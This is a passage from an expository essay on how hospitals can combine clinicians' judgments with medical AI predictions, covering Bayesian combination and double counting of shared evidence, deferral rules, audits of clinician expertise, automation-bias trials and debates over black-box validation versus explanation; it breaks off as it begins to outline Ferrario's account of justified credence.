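Another test is often the best response to a disagreement. Suppose the test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the treatment threshold is 50%. For a patient whom only the model flagged, a positive result raises the probability from 32% to 81% and a negative one lowers it to 5%, so whether to treat depends on the result. For a patient whom neither flagged, even a positive result raises the probability to only 12%, so the test would not change the treatment decision.

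Two opinions can also justify a treatment that neither could justify alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The model and the clinician each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, gives a 6.5% probability of disease, and flags from both give 83.1%. A test of the model alone could make it look useless for treatment decisions, even though it would be very useful alongside the clinician. But the 83.1% is correct only if the two make their errors independently.

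### Counting the same evidence twice

A hospital that knows only the separate sensitivities and specificities of the model and the clinician might multiply their likelihood ratios, as in the rare-disease example. In the record of 1,000 patients, a flag from the model has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.12 = 7.3, and a flag from the clinician has a ratio of 0.82 / 0.13 = 6.3. The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying all three gives odds of 11.6 for a patient flagged by both, which is a probability of 92%, whereas the true figure in the record is 79%.

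| Who flagged the patient | Assuming independence | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 92% | 79% |
| Only the model | 28% | 32% |
| Only the clinician | 18% | 18% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The shortcut causes the largest errors when the model and the clinician agree. If their errors were independent, both would have flagged about 12 of the 800 healthy patients, but both flagged 40. Some healthy patients probably had a misleading sign, such as a fever after surgery, that both mistook for a sign of the disease. The second flag is then based partly on the same evidence as the first.

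This mistake can make a clinician's decisions worse than they would have been without the model. Suppose the treatment is dangerous and its threshold is 85%. Without the model, the clinician knows that her flag means a 61% probability of disease (164 of 268), so she doesn't treat. When the model also flags the patient, the true probability rises only to 79%, but she multiplies the ratios, gets 92% and treats. She would treat all 190 patients whom both flagged, including the 40 healthy ones. At this threshold a needless treatment does 5.7 times as much harm as a needed one does good, so the harm to those 40 outweighs the benefit to the other 150.

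Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and work out when it makes an informative model harmful. In their framework, all clues about an unknown quantity, such as the severity of an illness, are equally informative. The clinician estimates the quantity by averaging the clues she has, and the model outputs the average of its own. The overlap λ is the share of the model's clues that she already has. She knows how accurate each average is but treats the two as independent evidence, so she counts the shared clues twice.

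Let n be the number of clues the clinician has and m the number the model has, and let the prior be worth k clues. If one clue alone has an error variance of 1, the expected squared errors are:

- clinician alone: 1 / (k + n)
- model alone: 1 / (k + m)
- clinician who sees the model's answer and double counts: 1 / T + 2λm / T², where T = k + n + m

Comparing the first and last of these shows that the model makes the clinician's estimates worse if she already has more than half of its clues and m is less than (2λ − 1)(k + n). If she has fewer than half of them, she does better with the model than without it, even if she double counts.

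Suppose the prior is worth one clue and the clinician has nine clues, which include three quarters of the model's. If she ignores this overlap, using the model increases her expected squared error when the model has fewer than five clues. The table gives her expected squared error with each of three models, along with the error she could achieve by allowing for the overlap.

| Model's clues | Clinician alone | With the model, double counting | With the model, allowing for overlap | Model alone |
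|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The weakest model mostly repeats information the clinician already has, so she gives too much weight to the errors in that information. The middle model adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. The strongest model has all of her information and more, so she would do better to adopt its answer unchanged. If the overlap were above 95% in this example, a clinician who double counts could not do better than both the model alone and her own judgment alone, however strong the model was.

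Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same pool of data. They conclude that the model alone will eventually beat a clinician who uses it. This assumes clinicians never learn to allow for the overlap, since a clinician who did would never do worse than the model. The framework also leaves out yes-or-no diagnoses and clues of very different strength, and nobody has yet used it to measure the overlap in a hospital. Still, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did ignore the overlap, treating AI predictions as independent of their own information.

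### Formulas that combine the two opinions

The two-opinion table treats every flag from the model alike, although a patient with a 95% predicted risk is a different case from one with 55%. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, proposed a method that uses the model's probability together with a person's plain answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their formula reduces to

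combined odds = odds from the model × likelihood ratio of the clinician's answer

The clinician in the record failed to flag 18% of patients with the disease and 87% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio for not flagging is 0.18 / 0.87 = 0.21. If the model gives a patient a 70% risk and the clinician doesn't flag her, the combined probability is 33%. If the model gives her a 95% risk instead, the combined probability is 80%. The model's probabilities have to be well calibrated, so Kerrigan and colleagues rescale them first.

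They tested the method on everyday photographs. On one set, the model misclassified 11.1% of the images and people misclassified 10.0%, but the combination misclassified only 6.6%. They also note that a weighted vote between two parties can never beat the better one, because the party with more weight always decides the result. The rule that required both the model and the clinician to flag a patient could beat the model because it follows the clinician when only the model flags the patient, and the model when only the clinician does.

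The formula assumes that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, the clinician's answer is unrelated to the model's. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their photographs. The relationship is strong in the hospital's record, which has three times as many shared false alarms as would be expected if the answers were unrelated.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the formula always distorts a perfect model's predictions if the person's answers are at all informative. Suppose a model already makes perfect use of everything the clinician can see, and it gives a patient a 70% risk. The clinician's flag adds no information, so the correct risk is still 70%, but the formula raises it to 94%.

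Their experiments fit the theory. When people and a classifier judged the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combination with the human judgments. In a simulation using skin lesion images, the best-calibrated model did give the best combination when the simulated clinician knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the model saw only the image. So the formula is better suited to a nurse reporting what she saw at the bedside than to a radiologist reading the same scan as the model.

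A hospital with a paired record can avoid the assumption by fitting a second, simpler model that predicts the disease from the first model's probability and the clinician's answer. The simplest version is the two-opinion table with separate rows for different levels of predicted risk, whose counts already include the overlap. Each row soon contains few patients, so the hospital would need partial pooling, as it did for dialysis patients.

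Even this method loses some of what the clinician knows. Her answer counts the same whether she is nearly certain or barely leaning one way, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a combination based on such answers generally can't recover the difference. Asking her for a probability would help if the hospital also checked her calibration. The hospital would still need the paired record, because Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two parties.

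### Handing the case to one party

A hospital can use a rule that gives each case to either the model or the clinician instead of combining their opinions, which computer scientists call learning to defer. The ideal rule gives a case to the clinician if her chance of being right is higher than the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. Using only one opinion per case saves clinicians' time and avoids double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their errors in using AI, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

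The rule assumes that the hospital can tell from the recorded data which cases the clinician will judge better than the model. This is difficult if she relies on unrecorded information. Suppose the model is correct for 80% of a certain group of patients. The clinician notices a telling sign at the bedside in a quarter of the group, and she is correct for 95% of those patients and 60% of the rest. Her average is 69%, so the rule gives every case to the model. If the rule could take the sign into account, it would give her that quarter and raise the overall accuracy to about 84%. Nalisnick and colleagues show that no rule limited to the recorded data can close this gap. A hospital could narrow it by letting clinicians override the model when they see such a sign.

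It is easier to find the cases that need a clinician when the model and the clinician see the same data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups patients whom a set of algorithms can't tell apart, then checks whether clinicians can. Eight algorithms had read 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all 500, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 X-rays, and each radiologist could partly separate the true cases from the false alarms among them.

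Leaving those 148 patients to a radiologist wouldn't necessarily reduce errors. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had atelectasis and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so the number of errors hardly changed. The same radiologist's answers are more useful as evidence about each patient's probability of atelectasis, which was 72% for the whole group, 79% for patients the radiologist flagged and 49% for those the radiologist cleared. That difference could matter if the threshold for further treatment were 60%. The reference standard was a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favored the three radiologists in the comparison.

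### The broken leg

The most persuasive reason to override a model is a decisive fact missing from its inputs. Grove and Meehl discuss an example from Meehl's 1954 book. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. Each such fact is too rare to include in the formula, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect many people.

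Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but think that clinicians find such exceptions far too often. When clinician and formula agree, they are equally accurate, so clinicians would be more accurate overall if they were right in most of the cases where they overrode the formula. The studies show that clinicians usually aren't more accurate, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Clinicians may not notice this, because they remember the formula's mistakes that they caught and forget the correct predictions they overruled.

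This argument has two gaps, the first of which Grove and Meehl point out themselves. In many disagreements, the clinician has no special fact about the patient and has only weighed the usual facts differently or inconsistently. Counting these together with disagreements based on a special fact could hide the good overrides. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

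The argument's other gap is that it counts all errors equally. In the two-opinion table, when a clinician flags a patient and the model does not, she is wrong 82% of the time. If the treatment threshold is 10%, she should still override the model and treat, because the patient's 18% probability of disease is above the threshold.

Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is so convincing because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast is very unlikely to go out. Most clinical overrides are less certain on both counts. A nurse may think a patient looks well, but another nurse might disagree, and patients who look well sometimes have sepsis.

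Suppose the model flags a patient because of a blood result, and the nurse, who doesn't think the patient has the disease, finds that the blood came from someone else. The flag is then no longer evidence about this patient. The probability of disease falls from 32% to the rate in the record among all patients whom the clinician didn't flag, which is 36 of 732, or 5%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the nurse is justified in overriding the model. If she only suspects a mix-up, the probability is somewhere between 5% and 32%. She would have to be at least 81% sure of the mix-up to bring it below 10%, so she would do better to check the label than to guess.

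The clinician also has to avoid counting a reason twice. The clinicians in the record had examined their patients too, and many must have dismissed a flag because the patient looked well. Of the patients they dismissed, 32% had the disease. That figure already reflects how well the patients looked, so she can't lower it again because her own patient looks well. She can lower it if the sample was mislabeled, because very few of the earlier disagreements would have involved a mislabeled sample.

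A clinician is therefore justified in overriding a flag when she has checked a fact that the model lacked and that fact is stronger than the usual reasons for disagreeing with the model. The fact must also bring the probability below the threshold for the action in question.

### Testing whether clinicians add information

A hospital can test whether its clinicians have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts, such as pulse and hemoglobin, to estimate which of these patients need hospital treatment. The researchers compared it with physicians' decisions to admit patients or send them home. A decision to admit counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure,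 died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within that time.

The physicians looked worse than the score. They made the correct decision for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%, while missing only slightly more of the patients who needed care (2%, compared with 1% for the physicians).

The test then paired patients whose nine facts were identical and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians had no extra information, a swap would be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the results worse and two made them better, a split that would almost never happen by chance. The physicians were using information that the nine facts left out. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which the score ignores.

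Being in the hospital may itself make a patient more likely to have an urgent procedure, which would then make the admission count as correct. This may account for part of the result. Specialists, not the emergency physicians, decided on procedures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

For a black-box model, the hospital can pair patients who received the same predicted risk. The two-opinion table already gives a rough version of this test. Among patients the model flagged, 79% had the disease if the clinician agreed and 32% if she didn't, so her opinion adds a lot of information to the flag. Part of that difference could be because clinicians agree more often when the predicted risk is very high. Pairing patients with the same predicted risk would rule this out.

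Passing the test doesn't mean that overrides improve decisions. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up on the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues divided the patients into seven groups that simple algorithms couldn't split any further. Physicians' decisions were still informative within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain.

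The groups were more useful for deciding which patients physicians needed to see. One rule left a single group to the physicians and automatically admitted or discharged everyone in the other six, 86% of all patients. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99.7% for the physicians, and 54% of the patients who didn't need care, compared with 77% for the physicians. The rule therefore avoided roughly 14 needless admissions for each additional patient it missed, and whether that is worth it depends on the threshold. The researchers chose this rule from 2,187 after testing them all on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

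### Keeping a record of overrides

A test for added information covers clinicians as a group, so a hospital also needs to record clinicians' reasons for overriding the model to find out which reasons are good. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and argues that hospitals should treat overrides as expert judgments to learn from instead of as failures of the system. But an override shows only what the clinician preferred. A 90% override rate could mean that the alerts are poor or that clinicians have stopped reading them, and a hospital needs the patients' outcomes to tell which.

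Suppose the hospital had recorded a reason for each of the 82 patients whom only the model flagged:

| Reason for rejecting the flag | Patients | Had the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked error in the model's data | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| Patient looked well | 60 | 25 | 42% |

With a treatment threshold of 25%, clinicians should keep overriding the model when they find an error in its data, but stop overriding it when their only reason is that the patient looks well. If they had used the combined figure of 32%, they would have accepted every flag. The first row is small, but even the top of its 95% range, about 22%, is below the threshold. An average can also hide good overrides. Clinicians were right in only 70 of the 160 disagreements in the full record, but in 21 of the 22 where they had found an error.

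Clinicians have to record their reason for overriding the model before anyone knows the outcome, and the hospital should choose the categories of reasons in advance. Otherwise it could sort successful overrides into one category and failures into another. The hospital also needs to follow up the patients whose flags clinicians rejected, to avoid selective labels.

A later scan doesn't always show whether the model or the clinician was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of subsequent scans. The radiologists may have been wrong about many of these patients, but treatment could also have dissolved the clots by then. To find out, the hospital could ask independent radiologists to reread the original scans without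 telling them what the first radiologists or the AI had concluded.

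## Whether clinicians' trust follows the record

Most clinicians decide how far to trust a model by using it for a while and adjusting as they hear how some of the patients did, and few count its past disagreements with them. Clinicians who judge a model this way may end up trusting it about as much as a paired record would support, or far more or far less, and studies have found errors in both directions.

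### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the lung scan study mentioned above, shows clinicians getting used to a model over several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis tracked 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one hospital system. The sites began using the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it finds a clot, an orange alert shows the suspicious spot to the radiologist, who decides whether to agree.

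In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly leveled off. When the AI found no clot, they overruled it in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The radiologists may have learned that the flags they doubted were often right. They may also have slipped into automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it properly. The researchers add a third possibility, that hospitals encouraged agreement because a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. The fall from 30% to 12% fits all of these. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are correct:

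| | First year | Second year, if they learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected (of 12) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct flags rejected (of 88) | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| All flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Final diagnosis right | 78 | 96 | 84 |

Deferring also makes the diagnoses more accurate, because most flags are correct. A department that tracked only accuracy might be pleased with the last column, even though its radiologists now catch 4 false flags instead of 10. Telling the last two columns apart would require an independent diagnosis for the flagged scans, but the study had only the radiologists' own reports.

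The differences between radiologists don't show whether trust follows the record either. Radiologists who looked closely at the AI's highlighted image for about 8% of flags rejected 19% of their flags, and so did those who looked closely for 45%. The first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second checking it carefully. Some radiologists still rejected half of their flags after five years, but this could be chance rather than distrust, because a typical radiologist saw only about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had a 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 9% of those with seven flags would reject three or more.

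Follow-up scans add a little information. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag for only about 26 of these. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 8 of the 26 and neither found one in 17. If those 8 clots were already present at the first scan, the radiologists were wrong to reject 31% of these flags, with a 95% range of about 17% to 50%. But some of the clots may have been new, and doctors presumably rescanned the patients who worried them most.

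The follow-up figures also make it unlikely that radiologists learned much from later scans about when to trust the model's flags. A radiologist with an average workload saw about 13 flags a year and, at the first-year rate, rejected four. Only about one rejected flag in 20 led to another scan within a month, so this radiologist would learn the result of such a scan about once every five years. If radiologists did learn, it must have been mostly by other means, such as looking again at the highlighted image, talking to colleagues or seeing other test results.

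### Too little weight on good advice

Agarwal and colleagues could measure trust more directly because they controlled what radiologists saw. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of chest conditions from the X-rays of 324 past patients, sometimes with the AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. In two of the three versions of the experiment, each radiologist judged the same patients with and without the AI, which showed how much the AI changed their estimates.

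The radiologists had good reason to use the AI's predictions, since it was more accurate than 78% of them. Before they began, the researchers gave them a summary of its performance compared with radiologists and 50 example X-rays with its output, and required them to answer questions about the instructions correctly. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

The clinicians' estimates moved toward the AI's, narrowing the average gap by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. They gave the AI less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The researchers model this by raising the AI's likelihood ratio to a power, where 1 would be the correct weight. With a power of one half, for example, a ratio of 9 counts as 3, so a risk estimate that should rise from 10% to 50% would rise to 25%.

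Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction improves a judgment. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which is the double counting described earlier. The AI's advice helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

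*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that they gave the AI too little weight, so the result is probably not limited to these X-rays.

### Too much trust in wrong advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

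| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the recommendations, though use was optional. The physicians often failed to notice bad advice despite their training, but the trial doesn't show that they trusted the model more than its record justified. Someone who always follows a model that is right in 90% of disagreements will be misled in the other 10% and still do well overall. The researchers made half of the recommendations wrong, which physicians used to a better model would have had no reason to expect. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't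 tell whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

A reader study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how early experience with a model can mislead clinicians. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

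A radiologist who started with a flat prior and saw ten correct suggestions would have had a posterior of Beta(11,1) and put the probability that the next one was right at 92%. Only 70% of the remaining suggestions were right. So the radiologists' trust may have closely followed the record they had seen, but the researchers had arranged the first ten cases to make the AI look credible. A hospital can accidentally give its clinicians a similarly misleading record if a vendor demonstrates a model on easy cases.

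### Following the better-written explanation

RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a 2026 study from Seoul National University Hospital that tested whether readers could tell good advice from bad when both sounded plausible. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases from a list of possible answers, first alone and then with one of two language models, assigned at random. GPT-5, which received a radiologist's written description of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%. Both models gave reasons for their answers.

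AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that readers handled the model's advice better when the model expressed high confidence (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (2.06). Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). With an odds ratio of 1.71, a reader who would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion half the time would accept it 63% of the time.

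One patient had a fibrous tumor of the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested a different tumor, synovial sarcoma, with an argument that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Another patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers missed it at first, but all five got it right after reading the model's argument for it, which scored 5 out of 5. A reader who accepted any well-argued suggestion would have misdiagnosed the first patient, despite being right about the second.

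Expertise roughly halved the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). The cases came from a teaching collection and were probably harder than ordinary ones, so these readers may have had more reason than usual to rely on the model.

These experiments are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding, because a clinician can give a model too little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. Telling such a clinician to trust the model either more or less would correct some errors and add others.

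### Why personal experience is a poor sample

Clinicians usually learn only some of their patients' outcomes, and which ones they learn can depend on their own decisions. Suppose two radiologists each disagree with 20 of a model's clot flags, and the model is right about 10 of each radiologist's 20. The first radiologist always defers to the model, and the patients get blood thinners. If a later scan shows no clot, the treatment seems to have worked, so this radiologist discovers only 2 of the 10 false flags. The second always rejects the flag. Some of the patients with clots recover or go to another hospital, so this radiologist discovers only 2 of the 10 missed clots.

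The first radiologist has apparently seen the model win 18 of 20 disagreements, and the second has seen it win 2 of 20. With a flat prior, the first would be more than 99.9% sure that the model usually wins, and the second would be equally sure that it usually loses. Both conclusions would be wrong, or at least unsupported by the evidence, because the model's true share is exactly one half. More experience of the same kind would make both radiologists surer.

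The imbalance appears in the lung-scan study, where 3.7% of patients had another scan within 30 days after the radiologist and the AI agreed, compared with 7.2% after they disagreed. A radiologist who accepts a doubtful flag turns a disagreement into an agreement, which probably makes a later check less likely. For some conditions there may never be a clear answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which doctors can confirm only through imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy.

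Memory distorts the sample further. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A clot that the model missed last week, in a patient who nearly died, is likely to affect a radiologist's trust more than 30 routine scans the model read correctly. Suppose a clinician remembers every disagreement in which the model was wrong but only half of those in which it was right. A model that was right in 57 of 100 disagreements would seem to have been right in about 29 of 72, or 40%.

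### What ten disagreements can show

Even a clinician with perfect feedback and a perfect memory would have too few cases. This table starts from a flat prior and shows what one clinician could conclude after learning the truth about ten disagreements:

| Model right | Posterior | Mean | 95% range | Probability that model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Beta(4,8) | 33% | 11% to 61% | 11% |
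| 6 of 10 | Beta(7,5) | 58% | 31% to 83% | 73% |
| 8 of 10 | Beta(9,3) | 75% | 48% to 94% | 97% |

After the model wins six of ten comparisons with a clinician, its true win rate could easily be anywhere from one third to four fifths. The clinician can't rule out that the model usually loses, or that it is right three times as often as she is.

Colleagues with the same amount of experience with a model can also reach opposite conclusions about it, mostly by luck. If the model is right in 57% of disagreements in the long run, as in the hypothetical audit, about 22% of clinicians will see it lose at least six of their first ten disagreements, and about 12% will see it win eight or more.

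Ten resolved disagreements also take a long time to collect. In the lung-scan study, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 3.3% of scans, which is about four a year for a radiologist who reads ten scans a month. If the radiologist learned which was right only when the patient had another scan within 30 days, collecting ten resolved disagreements would take more than 30 years. A sepsis nurse would collect ten much faster, because alerts are more frequent and the outcome is usually known within days, but the range after ten would be just as wide.

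### What a department can do instead

A department can pool all its clinicians' disagreements with the AI. The hospital system in the lung-scan study had about 1,800 disagreements among the 53,880 scans with an AI result. If independent radiologists reread a random 200 of them, without knowing which answer was the AI's, the 95% range for the AI's share of correct answers would be about 14 percentage points wide, compared with 52 for one radiologist's ten disagreements. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise choose the cases they remember best.

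An excellent radiologist should be right in more disagreements with the model than a weak one, so the pooled share doesn't suit every clinician. Partial pooling, introduced earlier for dialysis patients, works here too. Suppose the model was right in 57% of the department's disagreements but in only three of one radiologist's ten. With a prior worth 20 cases, the model's estimated share against this radiologist is 48%, compared with 30% from the ten cases alone.

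The department should then show clinicians the results for disagreements, with separate figures for AI flags they would have rejected and for cases only they suspected. An accurate overall figure may not help them judge a disputed flag. For example, the AI and the radiologists agreed on 96.7% of lung scans, but mostly because neither found a clot in 88% of them. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had seen a summary of the AI's performance and still misused its advice.

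A second trial suggests that information about the individual case can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's average accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a color-coded accuracy rating (red, yellow or green) based on the judgments of three other language models. The trial's abstract reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

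The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions, but the rating for each case probably accounted for most of the combined effect. The average accuracy was the same for all six cases, so it couldn't have shown anyone which three recommendations were wrong. A department could build a similar signal from its own record, for example by showing how often the model had been right in past disagreements with clinicians about dialysis patients.

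All of this requires clinicians to keep recording their own judgment first, as in the audit, and to keep it hidden from the model. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to answer first in every case. For lung scans, this might take little extra time, because a typical radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the AI's alert arrived. RT Medical suggests that answering first also helps readers resist wrong advice, since the more confident readers in the Seoul study accepted less of it. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because every reader answered first.

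With both the first and the final answer on file, the department can measure whether trust follows the evidence. Suppose it checks 200 cases in which the clinician's first answer differed from the model's:

| | Model right (114 cases) | Model wrong (86 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician switched to the model's answer | 70 | 30 |
| Clinician kept the first answer | 44 | 56 |

The clinicians' final answers are right in 126 cases, or 63%. Always following the model would have given 57%, and always ignoring it 43%. The clinicians switched to the model's answer in half of the cases, and did so more often when it was right. Switching just as often, but regardless of whether the model was right, would have given 50%. For clinicians like these, the department would do better to find out in which kinds of disagreement the model tends to be right than to ask for more or less trust in general.

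## Whether a good record is enough without an explanation

Even if a department has a fair paired record and its clinicians trust the model exactly as far as that record supports, a clinician could still ask whether the record is a good enough reason to believe a prediction that nobody can explain. Holm separates two answers. On the Validation View, it is enough that the model has passed the same kind of tests as drugs and devices, as in the earlier argument about drugs. On the Explanation View, a clinician also needs an explanation that lets her understand why the model produced this output. Such explanations are usually post hoc, meaning that another method reconstructs them afterwards because nobody can get them directly from the model. A heat map, for example, colors the parts of a scan that mattered most to the output.

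### The case for validation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London made an influential comparison between black-box models and drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes these examples but disagrees with London. If a black box is more accurate than a simpler model, a hospital that picks the simpler one exposes its patients to extra errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for those errors.

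Explanations can also mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) warns that people find it hard not to read them as causal claims. A clinician may then trust a model because its explanation fits what she already thinks, or reject a good model because the explanation looks odd. Heat maps have another problem, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. They show which area of an image affected the prediction but not which feature in that area did, and a clinician is likely to assume it was the one she would have noticed. In the Seoul study described earlier, better-written reasons made readers accept more correct suggestions and more wrong ones.

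*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation can help clinicians even if it only approximates the model. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies real gases but still helps people understand them. The comparison is fair only if someone has checked the approximation, as physicists have done for gases. An explanation method therefore needs its own track record, such as how often the model's prediction changes when someone alters the feature the method highlights.

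### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that if a second program explains the first, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. They prefer computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer system's results if the system is reliable. In their imaginary example, a system calculates doses of chemotherapy, and its reliability justifies medical staff in believing that a dose is right without having to follow the calculation.

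The staff still need a way to tell that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek, only one of which is a history of success or failure. The others are verification and validation (comparing results with known solutions and real data), robustness analysis (checking that a result isn't an artifact of how someone built the model) and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma would add transparency, but are inconsistent about it. They argue that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

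In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán sorts the signs that a system is reliable into three groups. The first is technical robustness, which includes validation and past success. The second is scientific practice, meaning the experts' knowledge and how well the system or its results fit established science. The third is social, mainly open debate in which other researchers challenge the results.

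Durán's main example shows why past success is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.95. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, so the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that this doesn't justify inferring from someone's face that they are a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects crime to facial features such as the distance between a person's eyes.

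This is consistent with London's point about aspirin, which doctors also used without a theory. A claim can lack a known mechanism without contradicting what is already known. Doctors had no reason to think that a chemical couldn't relieve pain, but there are strong reasons to doubt that facial features reveal criminality.

Durán doesn't explain how to weigh one sign against another. The Bayesian procedure can include each of them, though choosing the numbers still takes judgment. A poor fit with medical knowledge lowers the prior. Robustness tests help decide how much weight to give an old record at a new hospital, and outside criticism of a study can justify adding more uncertainty for faults in the record.

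### Ferrario's account of justified credence

Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies reliabilism to the people who assess a model. The account builds on the philosopher Weng Hong Tang's theory of justified credence and has five steps:

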